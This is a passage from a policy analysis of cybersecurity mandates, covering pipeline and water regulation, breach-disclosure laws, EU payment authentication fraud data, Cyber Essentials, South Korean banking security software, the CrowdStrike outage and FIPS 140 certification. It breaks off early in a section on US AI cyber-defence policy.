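The second directive, issued in July, set short deadlines for resetting passwords and installing patches. Operators complained that it forced office security practices onto control systems, according to Duo's *TSA Updates Security Requirements For Pipeline Operators*. TSA also restricted publication of the directive, which made it harder for outsiders to scrutinise the rules and for companies to collaborate on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (2022).

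Operators responded by asking TSA to approve alternative measures. TSA at first counted more than 280 requests and called the number "unprecedented", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Cybersecurity directives being modified for oil, gas pipelines*. The count later passed 380, according to FCW's *TSA revises cyber rules for pipelines* (2022). One operator could make several requests. TSA's proposed permanent rule would cover 115 pipeline systems and facilities. If the directive covered about as many, operators made an average of more than three requests for each.

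TSA skipped the long consultation that slows down the grid standards, but then had to consider the same kind of technical objections one request at a time. It replaced the deadlines after a year. The attack on Colonial Pipeline hit the company's business systems, so it better supported strict deadlines for office computers than for the equipment that moves the fuel.

The July 2022 version let operators propose their own measures, so TSA had to check whether each company was carrying out its own plan. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2023) found that TSA had not ensured that every operator met the original directives on time. According to HSToday, TSA had no formal system for tracking operators' compliance. Some of the missed requirements may have been impractical, but without good records TSA could not easily distinguish them from requirements that operators had neglected.

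GAO also found in January 2024 that the directives did not match leading practices against ransomware, even though a ransomware attack had prompted them. TSA had no way to measure whether its efforts on internet-connected devices in transport were working.

The directives last only a year at a time, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. It planned to issue a permanent rule by late 2024, according to MeriTalk, but that November it published only a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the rule was still not final in June 2026 and warned that the Trump administration's efforts to reduce regulation could delay it further.

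The proposal would cover 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. That averages about $730,000 per operator per year, though the 71 bus companies would pay much less because they would only have to report incidents. TSA used its emergency power to issue orders within weeks of the attack, but more than five years later it still had no permanent rule.

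### The failed attempt to inspect water systems

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had weaker legal authority than TSA. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during sanitary surveys, their regular inspections of water systems' treatment, pumps and storage. EPA presented this as an interpretation of its existing rules, so it did not go through the full rulemaking process.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the order in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that EPA had exceeded its powers and skipped the required public consultation. Utilities also doubted that sanitary inspectors had the expertise to judge computer security. A federal appeals court put the order on hold in July 2023, and EPA withdrew it in October, before the court had decided who was right.

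The order therefore did not last long enough to show whether the inspections would have improved security. A 2018 law still requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and to certify that they have done so. But it does not specify which protections they must adopt.

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most are small. Many belong to towns that must pay for security from the same budget as pipes and treatment. They probably also face the hiring problems that interviewees described at small municipal power companies. One interviewee said that a utility in a very poor county could hardly hire anyone because city employees had to live in the city.

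### The 2026 attacks on water utilities

In April 2026, federal agencies warned that Iranian-linked attackers were exploiting internet-connected control devices, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs) from Rockwell Automation (Virginia Department of Health, *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory*, 2026). In late July, attackers hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota (Shea, *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states*, 2026). The attackers changed passwords to lock operators out of PLCs and altered network addresses to disconnect the devices.

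The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported flooding and loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some had to run equipment by hand for long periods, according to MeriTalk's *CISA urges water utilities to disconnect exposed systems*.

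The total damage is uncertain. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) cautions that the published figures count different things and that investigators were still working out how many of the Minnesota systems had been disrupted. Officials suspected Iranian-linked groups but had not formally blamed them by late August.

CISA observed more than 100 exposed systems in the water sector that July, three months after the warning. The warning may have persuaded other utilities to disconnect theirs, but CISA could only urge the rest to act. Disconnecting a PLC from the public internet is much easier than replacing it, and resembles the jobs that federal agencies finished fastest under binding directives. A regulator could check the result with an external scan. A utility whose staff depend on remote access would still need a secure way to connect, which a small town might not have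 the money or skills to set up.

Attackers have since turned to another brand, using AI-assisted scripts to find and target vulnerable Siemens PLCs, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*. Meanwhile, CISA is cutting back services that support critical infrastructure, according to Alger (2026) in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*. Small utilities that can't afford their own specialists are likely to miss that help most.

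### Two proposals for water

Two bills in Congress would give somebody clear authority over water security. The Water Cyber Shield Act, which two senators introduced in August 2026, would let EPA set standards, assess utilities and make them fix serious weaknesses. States with enough capacity could take over enforcement. The bill would also add $300 million a year for cybersecurity to existing federal water funds. Split evenly among the country's community water systems, that would be about $6,000 each per year, and wastewater plants would need a share too. That might pay for a secure remote connection, but it is too little to hire a security specialist.

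The other bill, H.R. 2594, would create a water version of NERC. An organisation made up largely of utilities would write and enforce the rules, and EPA would approve them. This could prevent mistakes like TSA's impractical deadlines, because people who run water systems would help draft the requirements. But the grid standards depend on volunteers, and one interviewee from the power industry decided against joining a drafting team because the meetings would have left too little time for their regular job. A town with two or three water operators could spare even less time, so large utilities might end up writing rules for small ones.

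H.R. 2594 had not had a hearing by late August 2026, nearly 17 months after its introduction, and the Senate bill had one cosponsor. Either approach would probably take years to produce a full set of standards. In the meantime, Congress could give EPA a narrower power to order utilities to take exposed controllers off the public internet, and could pay for secure remote access where small systems need it.

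## Whether mandates reduce breaches and fraud

A regulator can scan the internet to see whether water utilities have disconnected their controllers, but the scan won't show how many attacks this prevented. Most data on security mandates have the same limitation. A few laws and schemes have figures on fraud, identity theft or insurance claims, which suggest that some requirements reduce losses, though the largest reported reductions are based on weak comparisons.

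### Laws that require disclosure

The best-designed studies examine breach-disclosure laws, which make companies tell people when someone has stolen their personal data but don't require companies to install anything. Every US state now has such a law, but the states passed them in different years, so researchers could compare identity theft in states with and without one.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) made this comparison with data from the US Federal Trade Commission and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6 per cent. An earlier version, which covered 2002 to 2007, found a fall of only 2 per cent, according to Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The laws could not have had a very large effect, because company breaches caused at most 35 per cent of known identity thefts. But the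 estimates may be too low if warnings led people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari used identity theft reports since 2000 and a newer method called synthetic control. The method compares each state that passed a law with an average of other states, weighted to match that state's trend in identity theft before the law. The average estimates what would have happened without the law. Kesari argues that the laws differ too much to treat as one policy. For example, they vary in whether companies must also notify regulators, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

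The usual argument for these laws is that customers will abandon a company that loses their data, so companies will improve their security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers abandoned Home Depot, a US chain of home improvement stores, after a breach. In September 2014 the public learned that thieves had been stealing card numbers from its tills for months, about 56 million in all. The researchers obtained 20 weeks of debit card sales at 302 stores from a large bank. They compared 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could leave more easily if a Lowe's was nearby.

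They found no sign that customers had left. The estimated effect on sales was zero, but the margin of error included a fall of about 16 per cent. The estimate for visits was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who stopped going to Home Depot whether or not there was a Lowe's nearby.

Disclosure laws may reduce identity theft even if customers don't punish companies. Someone who receives a warning can cancel a card or watch for fraud, so the thief gains less from the stolen data. The laws might help victims this way without making companies harder to break into. Home Depot's case fits this explanation. Criminals had used related software against Target the year before, but the publicity did not lead Home Depot to protect its tills in time.

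### Europe's rule for authenticating payments

Europe has detailed fraud figures for a rule that does require technology. The rule requires "strong customer authentication" (SCA), the European Union's term for MFA on payments. For remote payments, it also requires an approval code that works only for a particular amount and recipient, so a thief can't use the code to pay someone else.

The rule took effect in September 2019, but regulators gave online card payments until the end of 2020 because much of the industry wasn't ready. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), compares fraud rates for payments with and without SCA from 2022 to 2024. Earlier data are incomplete, so the report can't show how much fraud fell when the rule began.

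In 2024, the fraud rate on card payments within the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) was twice as high without strong customer authentication (SCA) as with it. On card payments to sellers outside the area, the rate was three times as high without SCA by value and four times as high by number of payments.

These comparisons are hard to interpret because of the rule's exemptions. Banks and other payment providers may skip SCA for several kinds of payment, including small contactless payments, recurring payments, payments to trusted recipients, transfers between a customer's own accounts and payments through companies' secure payment systems. A provider that uses an exemption bears the cost of any unauthorised payment, so it has a reason to use exemptions carefully. In 2024, 60 per cent of electronic card payments by number, and 36 per cent by value, went through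 without SCA.

Payments exempt from SCA are often safer to begin with. Among bank transfers, those with SCA had a higher fraud rate than those without it, but SCA is unlikely to have caused the difference. Providers tended to apply SCA to larger and riskier transfers, and the most common exemption was for companies' secure payment systems, where the fraud rate was about 0.0001 per cent. The EBA and ECB also describe transfers between a customer's own accounts as an unlikely target for fraud, although in some periods their data show more fraud on these than on the average transfer.

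For cards, the bias could go either way. Most in-person card payments without SCA are contactless, and their fraud rate rounds to zero, which makes payments without SCA look safer. But payments with SCA also include in-person purchases, which are much safer than online ones, and this makes SCA look more effective. A fairer test would compare online purchases with and without SCA, matched by size and type of shop.

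Under one exemption, a provider with a low fraud rate may skip strong customer authentication (SCA) for remote payments of up to €500 that its analysis rates as low-risk. In 2024, fraud on card payments exempted this way was between 0.08 and 0.09 per cent by value, about the same as the 0.091 per cent for all remote card payments. The rate should have been clearly lower if providers were good at picking out safe payments. Either their analysis was not very accurate, or skipping SCA let through enough fraud to offset much of the benefit of picking safer payments.

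Providers classified 26 per cent of the remote card payments without SCA as outside the rule's scope. These payments had the highest fraud rate of any group, at 0.16 to 0.18 per cent. The EBA and ECB think the share is high enough to warrant investigating whether providers are applying the rule correctly.

The fraud rate on card payments was about 17 times as high when the seller's provider was outside the European Economic Area, where the law may not require strong customer authentication (SCA), as on domestic payments. SCA probably explains only part of this gap, because even payments with SCA had much more fraud when they went outside the area. Criminals may prefer foreign sellers for other reasons, such as weaker checks on delivery addresses or older card technology.

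### Fraudsters turn to the customer

SCA can stop a thief who has stolen a password, but it does little when the thief persuades the customer to make the payment. For example, a caller who claims to be from the bank might convince someone to move their savings to a "safe" account. The customer then passes every check, and the payment goes to the criminal.

This kind of deception accounted for 65 per cent of the value of bank transfer fraud in 2023 and 74 per cent in 2024. Total transfer fraud rose by 24 per cent to €2.5 billion. Losses from deception therefore grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while other transfer fraud fell from about €700 million to €650 million. Criminals switching methods would produce this pattern, although deception might also have increased without SCA.

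EBA (2025) says that strong customer authentication still works against the fraud it was designed to stop, but that fraud based on deceiving the payer will require new measures. Since October 2025, most payment providers in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account before sending a transfer. This should help when a criminal poses as a known company, but less when the victim believes the criminal's explanation for why the names differ.

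Banks also have less reason to prevent bank-transfer fraud than card fraud. Customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024, compared with 38 per cent for cards. Making banks cover more of these losses might encourage them to delay suspicious transfers, much as the chip-card liability shift encouraged shops to buy new terminals, but it could also make customers less careful.

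Total fraud can keep rising even if SCA works well. In Ireland, where SCA applies, fraud losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025 to €180 million, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reports that more than 10 per cent of people said they had been victims of fraud that year, up from 3.9 per cent in 2019. Both figures might have been higher without SCA. Across the EEA, the value of fraud rose 17 per cent in 2024, but the total value of payments also grew, and the overall fraud rate stayed at about 0.002 per cent.

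### Which controls go with fewer incidents

No breach register for companies is as complete as Europe's payment data, so researchers mostly compare organisations that have a security control with those that don't. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 such studies, 11 from industry and seven from academics. Each study linked security measures at real organisations to outcomes such as infected machines, ransomware or insurance claims.

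In one of the studies, the insurance broker Marsh compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. The table shows six of the 11 controls Marsh tested. The last column gives Marsh's ratio as a percentage, so "twice as unlikely" would appear as 50 per cent fewer claims.

| Control | Times less likely to claim | Implied reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down unneeded features) | 5.58 | 82% |
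| Control of administrators' accounts | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of individual machines | 2.23 | 55% |
| Staff training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| MFA | 1.44 | 31% |

Other studies also found that organisations with fewer systems exposed to attack had fewer incidents. Fast patching was consistently one of the best predictors of fewer incidents. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unresolved critical flaw were 33 per cent more likely to make a claim, and those using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

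MFA's position at the bottom of Marsh's list is surprising, because a study of Microsoft accounts found that it cut the risk of a takeover by 99 per cent. At Google, login prompts on a user's device stopped 94 per cent of phishing attacks and 76 per cent of attacks aimed at a particular person.

Gaps in coverage could explain some of the difference. Suppose attackers take over one of a company's 1,000 accounts in an average year. If the company puts MFA on 950 of them, and MFA stops 99 per cent of takeovers, the average should fall to about 0.06 a year. But if attackers keep trying until they find one of the other 50 accounts, the company may gain very little. Woods and Seymour also suggest that Marsh's customers may face more capable attackers than ordinary email users do. Companies can also make insurance claims for attacks that don't involve passwords.

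Some of the apparent benefit of the controls in the table may also come from good management, because Marsh tested each control separately. Another study in the review found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81 per cent of those without. MFA can't restore encrypted files, so companies with MFA were probably better prepared in other ways. A study of web hosting companies found that the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security measurements explained only another 3 per cent.

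Woods and Seymour conclude that how well an organisation uses a control matters more than whether it has one, so mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. They would rather governments helped organisations use controls well, as CISA does with the KEV catalog.

The first conclusion has good support, but the second goes further than the evidence. Few of the 18 studies could test whether a control caused the better results, let alone whether an order to adopt it would have the same effect. Some orders target the processes that did best in the review. Federal agencies, which had binding deadlines, fixed KEV flaws faster than organisations that only had the list. A rule that required MFA on every account and checked for gaps might have a larger effect than the modest one Marsh found.

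Woods and Seymour disclose that they both have ties to the insurer Coalition, and their review uses some of Coalition's data. They point out that the results mostly favour routine maintenance over products that a company could sell.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92 per cent claim

The UK has required many central government suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate since 2014. The scheme covers five controls: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a questionnaire, which an assessor reviews. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organisation's systems.

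In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government could now "prove" that the scheme worked. Clark's main evidence was that certified organisations were 92 per cent less likely to make an insurance claim. The figure came from the company that provides the free insurance included with the certificate, according to Anne W's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *A decade of Cyber Essentials*.

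That would be a remarkable effect for five basic controls. Certified organisations made 8 claims for every 100 from a similar number of uncertified ones, a bigger difference than Marsh found for any single control. In an Israeli survey that Woods and Seymour cite, 80 per cent of organisations reported an attack in the past year, compared with 42 per cent of those with six easy controls, including updates and MFA. That is a large reduction, but about half the size of the British one.

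The British figure has also changed a lot. The centre earlier put the reduction at 80 per cent, using claims from 2022. If both figures measured the same thing, certified organisations went from 20 claims for every 100 made by uncertified ones to 8 in a short time, although the five controls stayed broadly the same. The number of claims may be small enough for chance to matter, or the groups being compared may have changed.

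Careful organisations were probably more likely to get certified. In Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), certified organisations said they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway, and about three-quarters had taken security steps beyond the scheme. Some certified organisations might also have failed to claim after an attack because they forgot that their certificate came with insurance.

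There is also a bias in the other direction. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same organisations over several years, found that those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to improve their use of the five controls afterwards. If attacks prompt companies to get certified, certified companies will tend to have worse incident histories. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only incidents after certification, but a company that has already attracted attackers may still be at higher risk.

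Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. It did not try to measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer attacks, because attacks can be rare and victims may not report them. Among the holders, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of safety. The companies that issue the certificates distributed many of the survey invitations, so satisfied customers may be overrepresented.

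The evaluation also cites an earlier study in which the controls dealt with 99 per cent of flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour describe a later paper by the same researchers, who applied 200 randomly chosen flaws to four imaginary company networks. The researchers assumed the companies installed patches promptly, which many real companies don't. Real attackers also choose the flaws that work best for them rather than at random.

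Clark also claimed in the speech that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers when they require those suppliers to be certified. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, only 8 per cent of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction, and 57 per cent said it was too hard to tell. Clark may have used other data.

The government could learn more by studying organisations that had less choice about certification. Thirty-five per cent of certificate holders said government contracts were their main reason for first getting certified. If these organisations also made far fewer claims than similar companies without such contracts, selection would be a less plausible explanation. The comparison would also be more direct evidence of what the contract requirement had achieved.

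The certificate's effect on the whole economy has to be small, whatever it does for each holder. Only about 31,000 organisations held one in February 2024, fewer than 1 per cent of those eligible (The Record, *Trickle-down cyber economics*). But nearly a third of large companies had one, and an attack on a large company can affect many others.

### The data that a better study would need

Researchers could study two broader sets of rules with the kind of comparison they used for disclosure laws. New York's financial regulator has had detailed security rules for the banks, insurers and other firms it licenses since 2017. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, required member states to pass their own laws by October 2024, and many were late. Researchers could compare countries that passed their laws early with those that passed them later.

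Comparable incident records are hard to find. NIS2 also requires organisations to report serious incidents, so the official count may rise just as the security rules take effect. A bank that operates across the country will probably use the same login system everywhere, so New York's rules may also make it safer in other states. Comparing incidents between states would then understate the rules' effect.

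Insurance claims could help with both problems, since an insurer can record losses the same way before and after a law and knows which policyholders the law covers. But insurers have data only on their own customers and may change what their policies cover. Woods and Seymour suggest that the US government could also publish anonymised data from the incident reports that a 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to submit.

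To evaluate a mandate, researchers would need to know how each attacker got in, which controls the organisation was using at the time, and whether the mandate applied to it. They would also need to know which controls were in use at organisations that had no incident, and whether the mandate applied to them. If 60 per cent of victims had MFA, for example, that could mean MFA was useless or very effective, depending on whether 60 or 95 per cent of all organisations had it.

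## How required security products can cause harm

Required security products can cause damage, which a study would miss if it counted only the attacks a mandate prevented. North Korean hackers have broken into South Korean organisations through software that banks made their customers install. In July 2024, a faulty update to a widely used security product crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Rules can also keep flawed encryption in use or take up time that staff could have spent on better protection.

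### South Korea's banking software

As part of a digital government programme that began in 1997, South Korea required digital signatures for all online banking. Browsers couldn't yet handle them, so banks gave customers extra programs to install. Later laws also required firewalls, protection against keyloggers (programs that record what someone types) and software that collects details about the customer's computer to spot suspicious transactions. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) reported that the early programs relied on ActiveX, a Microsoft technology, so almost everyone in the country used Internet Explorer.

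Browsers normally stop web pages from reaching a computer's files or keyboard driver. The current Korean programs get around this by running constantly in the background and accepting requests from web pages. If a program does not properly check which site sent a request, a criminal's website can use it too.

In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2025), Yun, Jeong and colleagues tested seven programs that leading banks required and found 19 flaws. Two programs meant to stop keyloggers could be turned into keyloggers. In one of them, the bank's page starts the program and shares an encryption key with it, and the program encrypts each keystroke before passing it to the page. A malicious page could do the same and read whatever the victim typed, even in other applications.

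Another flaw undermined HTTPS. All seven programs installed a root certificate, which lets whoever holds the matching secret key vouch for the identity of any website. One vendor had hidden its key inside the program. The researchers extracted it and made a certificate for google.com that any computer with the program would accept. Uninstalling five of the seven programs left their root certificates on the computer.

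The researchers surveyed 400 people. Of those who used online banking, 97 per cent had installed such software, and 59 per cent of all respondents did not understand what it did. The researchers also checked the computers of 48 volunteers, mostly in their twenties. They found an average of nine such programs on each computer, and 27 of the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier.

Old versions stay in use partly because banks and other institutions, not the vendors, distribute the software. One insurance company was still offering a 2019 version of a program while a public service offered one from August 2023. Vendors also could not remove the feature that allowed keylogging until banks rewrote their websites, so they restricted access to it instead. US agencies had a similar problem when their email vendors would not let them switch off outdated encryption.

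North Korean hackers compromised 61 institutions in 2023 through flaws in this software, according to Yun and colleagues. South Korea's intelligence service estimated that one of the exploited programs was present on more than 10 million PCs, according to Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking... 'Gongdong Injeungseo' Inisafe (Comprehensive)*. Yun and colleagues appear to have misread this figure, which they report as the number of compromised computers.

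Another campaign, by the Lazarus hacking group, hit at least six South Korean organisations between November 2024 and February 2025, according to *Operation SyncHole*, a report by the security company Kaspersky. The group redirected selected visitors from a news site to a site it controlled. That site probably exploited a flaw in Cross EX, which helps the required security programs work in different browsers. Kaspersky inferred this from the pattern of infections and did not recover the exploit. The infected computers had the latest version of Cross EX, so prompt updating would not have protected them.

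How much fraud the programs prevented is unclear. Palant (2023) argues in *South Korea's banking security* that one typical program does little because it activates only on banking sites, and malware may already control the computer by then.

South Korea is an extreme case, since most US mandates apply to an organisation's own systems and not to the public's computers. But China also ordered the use of a flawed program, Green Dam, in 2009 before withdrawing the order, and Kazakhstan tried to make people install a government root certificate in 2019. South Korea could have required banks to verify payments but let them choose how, as Europe largely did. Banks could then have moved to the login standards that browsers now support. The law no longer requires the software, but 11 of the 17 leading banks still require it for logging in.

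### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon is an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product, the kind of software that US agencies had to adopt after 2021, though no regulator ordered anyone to buy Falcon by name. On 19 July 2024 an update to Falcon disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. An insurer estimated losses of $5.4 billion at Fortune 500 companies alone, according to PYMNTS.

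CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a feature added in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse Windows' internal messaging. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. The tests and early updates accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon never tried to read it. The July update required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the update because it also expected 21 inputs.

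Such a mistake in an ordinary application would usually close only that application. Falcon, however, runs partly in the kernel, the most trusted part of Windows. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies want to be there because their software can watch the whole system, start before most malware and resist attempts to switch it off. But kernel code can't simply fail and restart, so a serious error stops the whole computer. Falcon also loads as Windows starts, so affected machines crashed again each time they restarted. Some of the people who had to repair them were locked out of their own computers.

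CrowdStrike had sent the update at once to all its customers, who could not control the timing. If it had gone to 1 per cent of the affected machines first, and someone had noticed the crashes and stopped the update, about 85,000 computers would have failed. Slower updates leave some customers exposed to new attacks for longer. But Nolan points out in *Consequences of Compliance* (2024) that failures this severe usually show up within minutes, so even a short delay would have helped.

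CrowdStrike has since introduced staged updates and given customers more control over them. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft announced in June 2025 that security companies in its partner programme must also release updates gradually, and that it would soon let some of them test a way to run their products outside the kernel.

### Did compliance rules concentrate the market?

Nolan, a software engineer, argues that compliance requirements created a captive market for CrowdStrike and a few competitors. Banking is an example of how this could happen without an explicit order. US bank examiners use a shared handbook that lists 12 kinds of malware protection for banks to consider and does not require any particular product. But banks have to analyse their risks, and many pay consultants to do it. McKenzie, in *Why the CrowdStrike bug hit banks hard*, explains that the consultants recommend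 buying endpoint monitoring because it lets banks give examiners a simple answer. CrowdStrike's sales staff supply documents that match the product to the rules.

There is also evidence against the claim. The Stack's *Microsoft to nudge EDR out of the kernel* names seven EDR suppliers working with Microsoft, including CrowdStrike, so customers had a choice. Large suppliers also have an advantage unrelated to regulation, because an attack on one customer helps them protect the others. Regulators were also aware of the danger. *CrowdStrike Outage Is Another Warning for Banks* (Davies, 2024) reports that, before the outage, US bank supervisors had privately criticised how leading banks managed operational risks.

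Neither side has the data to settle the question. A list of seven suppliers does not show each one's market share, and CrowdStrike's small share of all Windows machines is little guide to its share in banks or airlines. A better test would compare market concentration among regulated companies with that among similar unregulated ones. The rules probably increased demand for EDR, but without that comparison it is much less clear that they steered customers towards one supplier.

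There is a stronger case that rules encouraged companies to put the software on nearly every machine. McKenzie says that part of somebody's job is to find unmonitored devices and bring them into compliance. High coverage helps catch intruders, but it also means one bad update can stop a whole company.

Having more suppliers would not necessarily reduce the average number of crashed machines. If four suppliers had equal shares of the market, and each was as likely to send out a bad update as a single supplier would be, the expected number of crashes would be the same. But each bad update would affect only a quarter of the machines, so a hospital that lost its computers might be able to send patients to a nearby hospital whose computers still worked.

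Outages on this scale are rare. A mandate could reduce the risk by requiring suppliers to release updates in stages and letting organisations keep a few recovery machines on a different product. Organisations can also practise working without computers. During the outage, the airline Ryanair boarded passengers using paper lists.

### When a patch costs a product its certificate

US agencies must protect sensitive data with encryption that meets FIPS 140, a NIST standard. A laboratory tests a product's cryptographic module, the part that does the encrypting, and sends a report to NIST, whose reviewers may ask for changes before certifying the module. This process keeps out badly made encryption but takes a long time. One module for Fortinet's wireless equipment had spent at least 348 days in NIST's queue, including 183 waiting for the review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP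 entry*.

NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" on its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page (2020). According to FedRAMP (2026), 285 modules were under review and 234 were in laboratory testing in July 2026. By 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had fallen to 181 modules. NIST is not responsible for all of the delay, since about 50 of the 172 modules listed by name were waiting for a laboratory to respond to NIST's comments.

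A certificate covers a particular version of a module. If someone finds a flaw in that version, the vendor may be able to fix it in a day, but changing the code can mean starting certification again. SafeLogic, which sells certified modules, says in *FedRAMP 20x makes cryptography compliance process easier* that this could take another two years. Until then, only the flawed version is certified, so an agency that follows the rule strictly has to use it even though attackers know how to exploit it.

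FedRAMP has acknowledged that cloud companies sometimes can't both use a certified module and avoid known flaws, and it generally prefers that they install the patch. FedRAMP's *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) accepts patched versions of certified modules even for services that must use certified encryption. This solution is sensible, but it covers only cloud services and excludes any new encryption methods that an update adds. A company that adds quantum-resistant encryption to an old module may therefore still have to wait for certification.

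The conflict between patching a product and keeping it certified can arise whenever someone finds a flaw in certified code, so it is probably common. There is no good count of the break-ins it has caused. NIST could avoid much of the conflict by letting a patched version keep its certificate for a limited time while reviewers check the changes.

The switch to a newer version of the standard created a second problem. NIST began accepting modules for FIPS 140-3 in September 2020 and planned to move all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to a "Historical" list after 21 September 2026. This change in status does not weaken a module's encryption. According to Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, agencies may keep using historical modules in existing systems but should not include them in new purchases.

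From June 2024, NIST tried to ease the backlog by issuing two-year interim certificates for modules that companies had submitted before that year. But a cloud company could still reach the deadline with its replacement module in the queue. FedRAMP told such companies either to switch to the uncertified replacement early or to keep the historical module, and to record either choice as a risk. NIST had announced the deadline years ahead, but companies needed its reviews to meet it. NIST could have tied the deadline to the length of the queue.

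### Paperwork and overlapping rules

Most mandates involve some paperwork, which harms security only if it takes staff away from more useful work. The evidence that this happens is mostly anecdote and opinion. For example, one electricity company spent 2,000 hours preparing for an audit, but it is unclear what its staff would otherwise have done.

Nolan argues that a company that buys an EDR product to satisfy a regulator may then be less likely to divide its network into zones or limit what each user can do, because those measures are harder to demonstrate to an auditor. If so, the loss could be serious. In Marsh's data, control of administrators' accounts was associated with a larger reduction in insurance claims than monitoring of individual machines. But Nolan also lists MFA among the neglected measures, even though a 2021 US government order required agencies to adopt both MFA and EDR.

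Some of the documents are also nearly worthless. McKenzie describes consultants producing a risk analysis for a bank by adding the bank's name and logo to a standard text. Federal auditors received similar template documents from some health care organisations.

Overlapping rules can make an organisation prove the same thing several times. A hospital that takes card payments has to follow both HIPAA and the card industry's security standard. Suppose a company faces three audits that each take 2,000 hours to prepare for, and 60 per cent of the evidence is the same. Preparing for them separately takes 6,000 hours. If the auditors accept the same evidence, the second and third audits take 800 hours each, and the total falls to 3,600. US bank regulators already reduce some of this duplication by sharing one examination handbook.

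Regulators can reply, with good evidence, that many organisations did little about security until someone forced them to. Federal agencies under a White House order signed a much larger share of their domains than other .gov owners did, and some water utilities left controllers exposed months after a federal warning. If an organisation was doing hardly any security work, paperwork can't displace much of it.

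The time spent documenting compliance is more likely to outweigh the benefits at organisations that already have good security, like the hospitals where Kwon and Johnson found no benefit from compliance. Regulators could save those organisations time by using external scans and automatic reports where possible, and asking for written evidence only about things a scan can't check.

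## Government orders and proposals on AI for cyber defence

The main US policies on AI and cyber defence since July 2025 set tasks and deadlines for federal agencies but do not order any company to use AI. They offer companies tools, information and advice. A hospital or utility can choose whether to use AI to find flaws, write or test patches, or detect and respond to intrusions, so for now these policies avoid South Korea's mistake of requiring flawed software on millions of computers.

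| Measure | Who has to act | Position of private companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal agencies | Encouraged to use AI defences |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies | Offered tools, free to refuse them |
| BOD 26-04, June 2026 | Federal civilian agencies | Affected only through government contracts |
| Gold Eagle clearinghouse, July 2026 | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | Free to take part |
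| New York financial regulator's advice, 2026 | Nobody | Licensed firms advised to review how fast they patch |
| Senate bill S. 4728, proposed June 2026 | CISA | No new duties |

### Why the pressure grew

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and exploit them. A congressional letter published by the Office of Representative Latta argued that the assessment mattered beyond Anthropic, because the model's hacking skills came from general progress in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. If so, restricting one model would only help until other companies' models could do the same.

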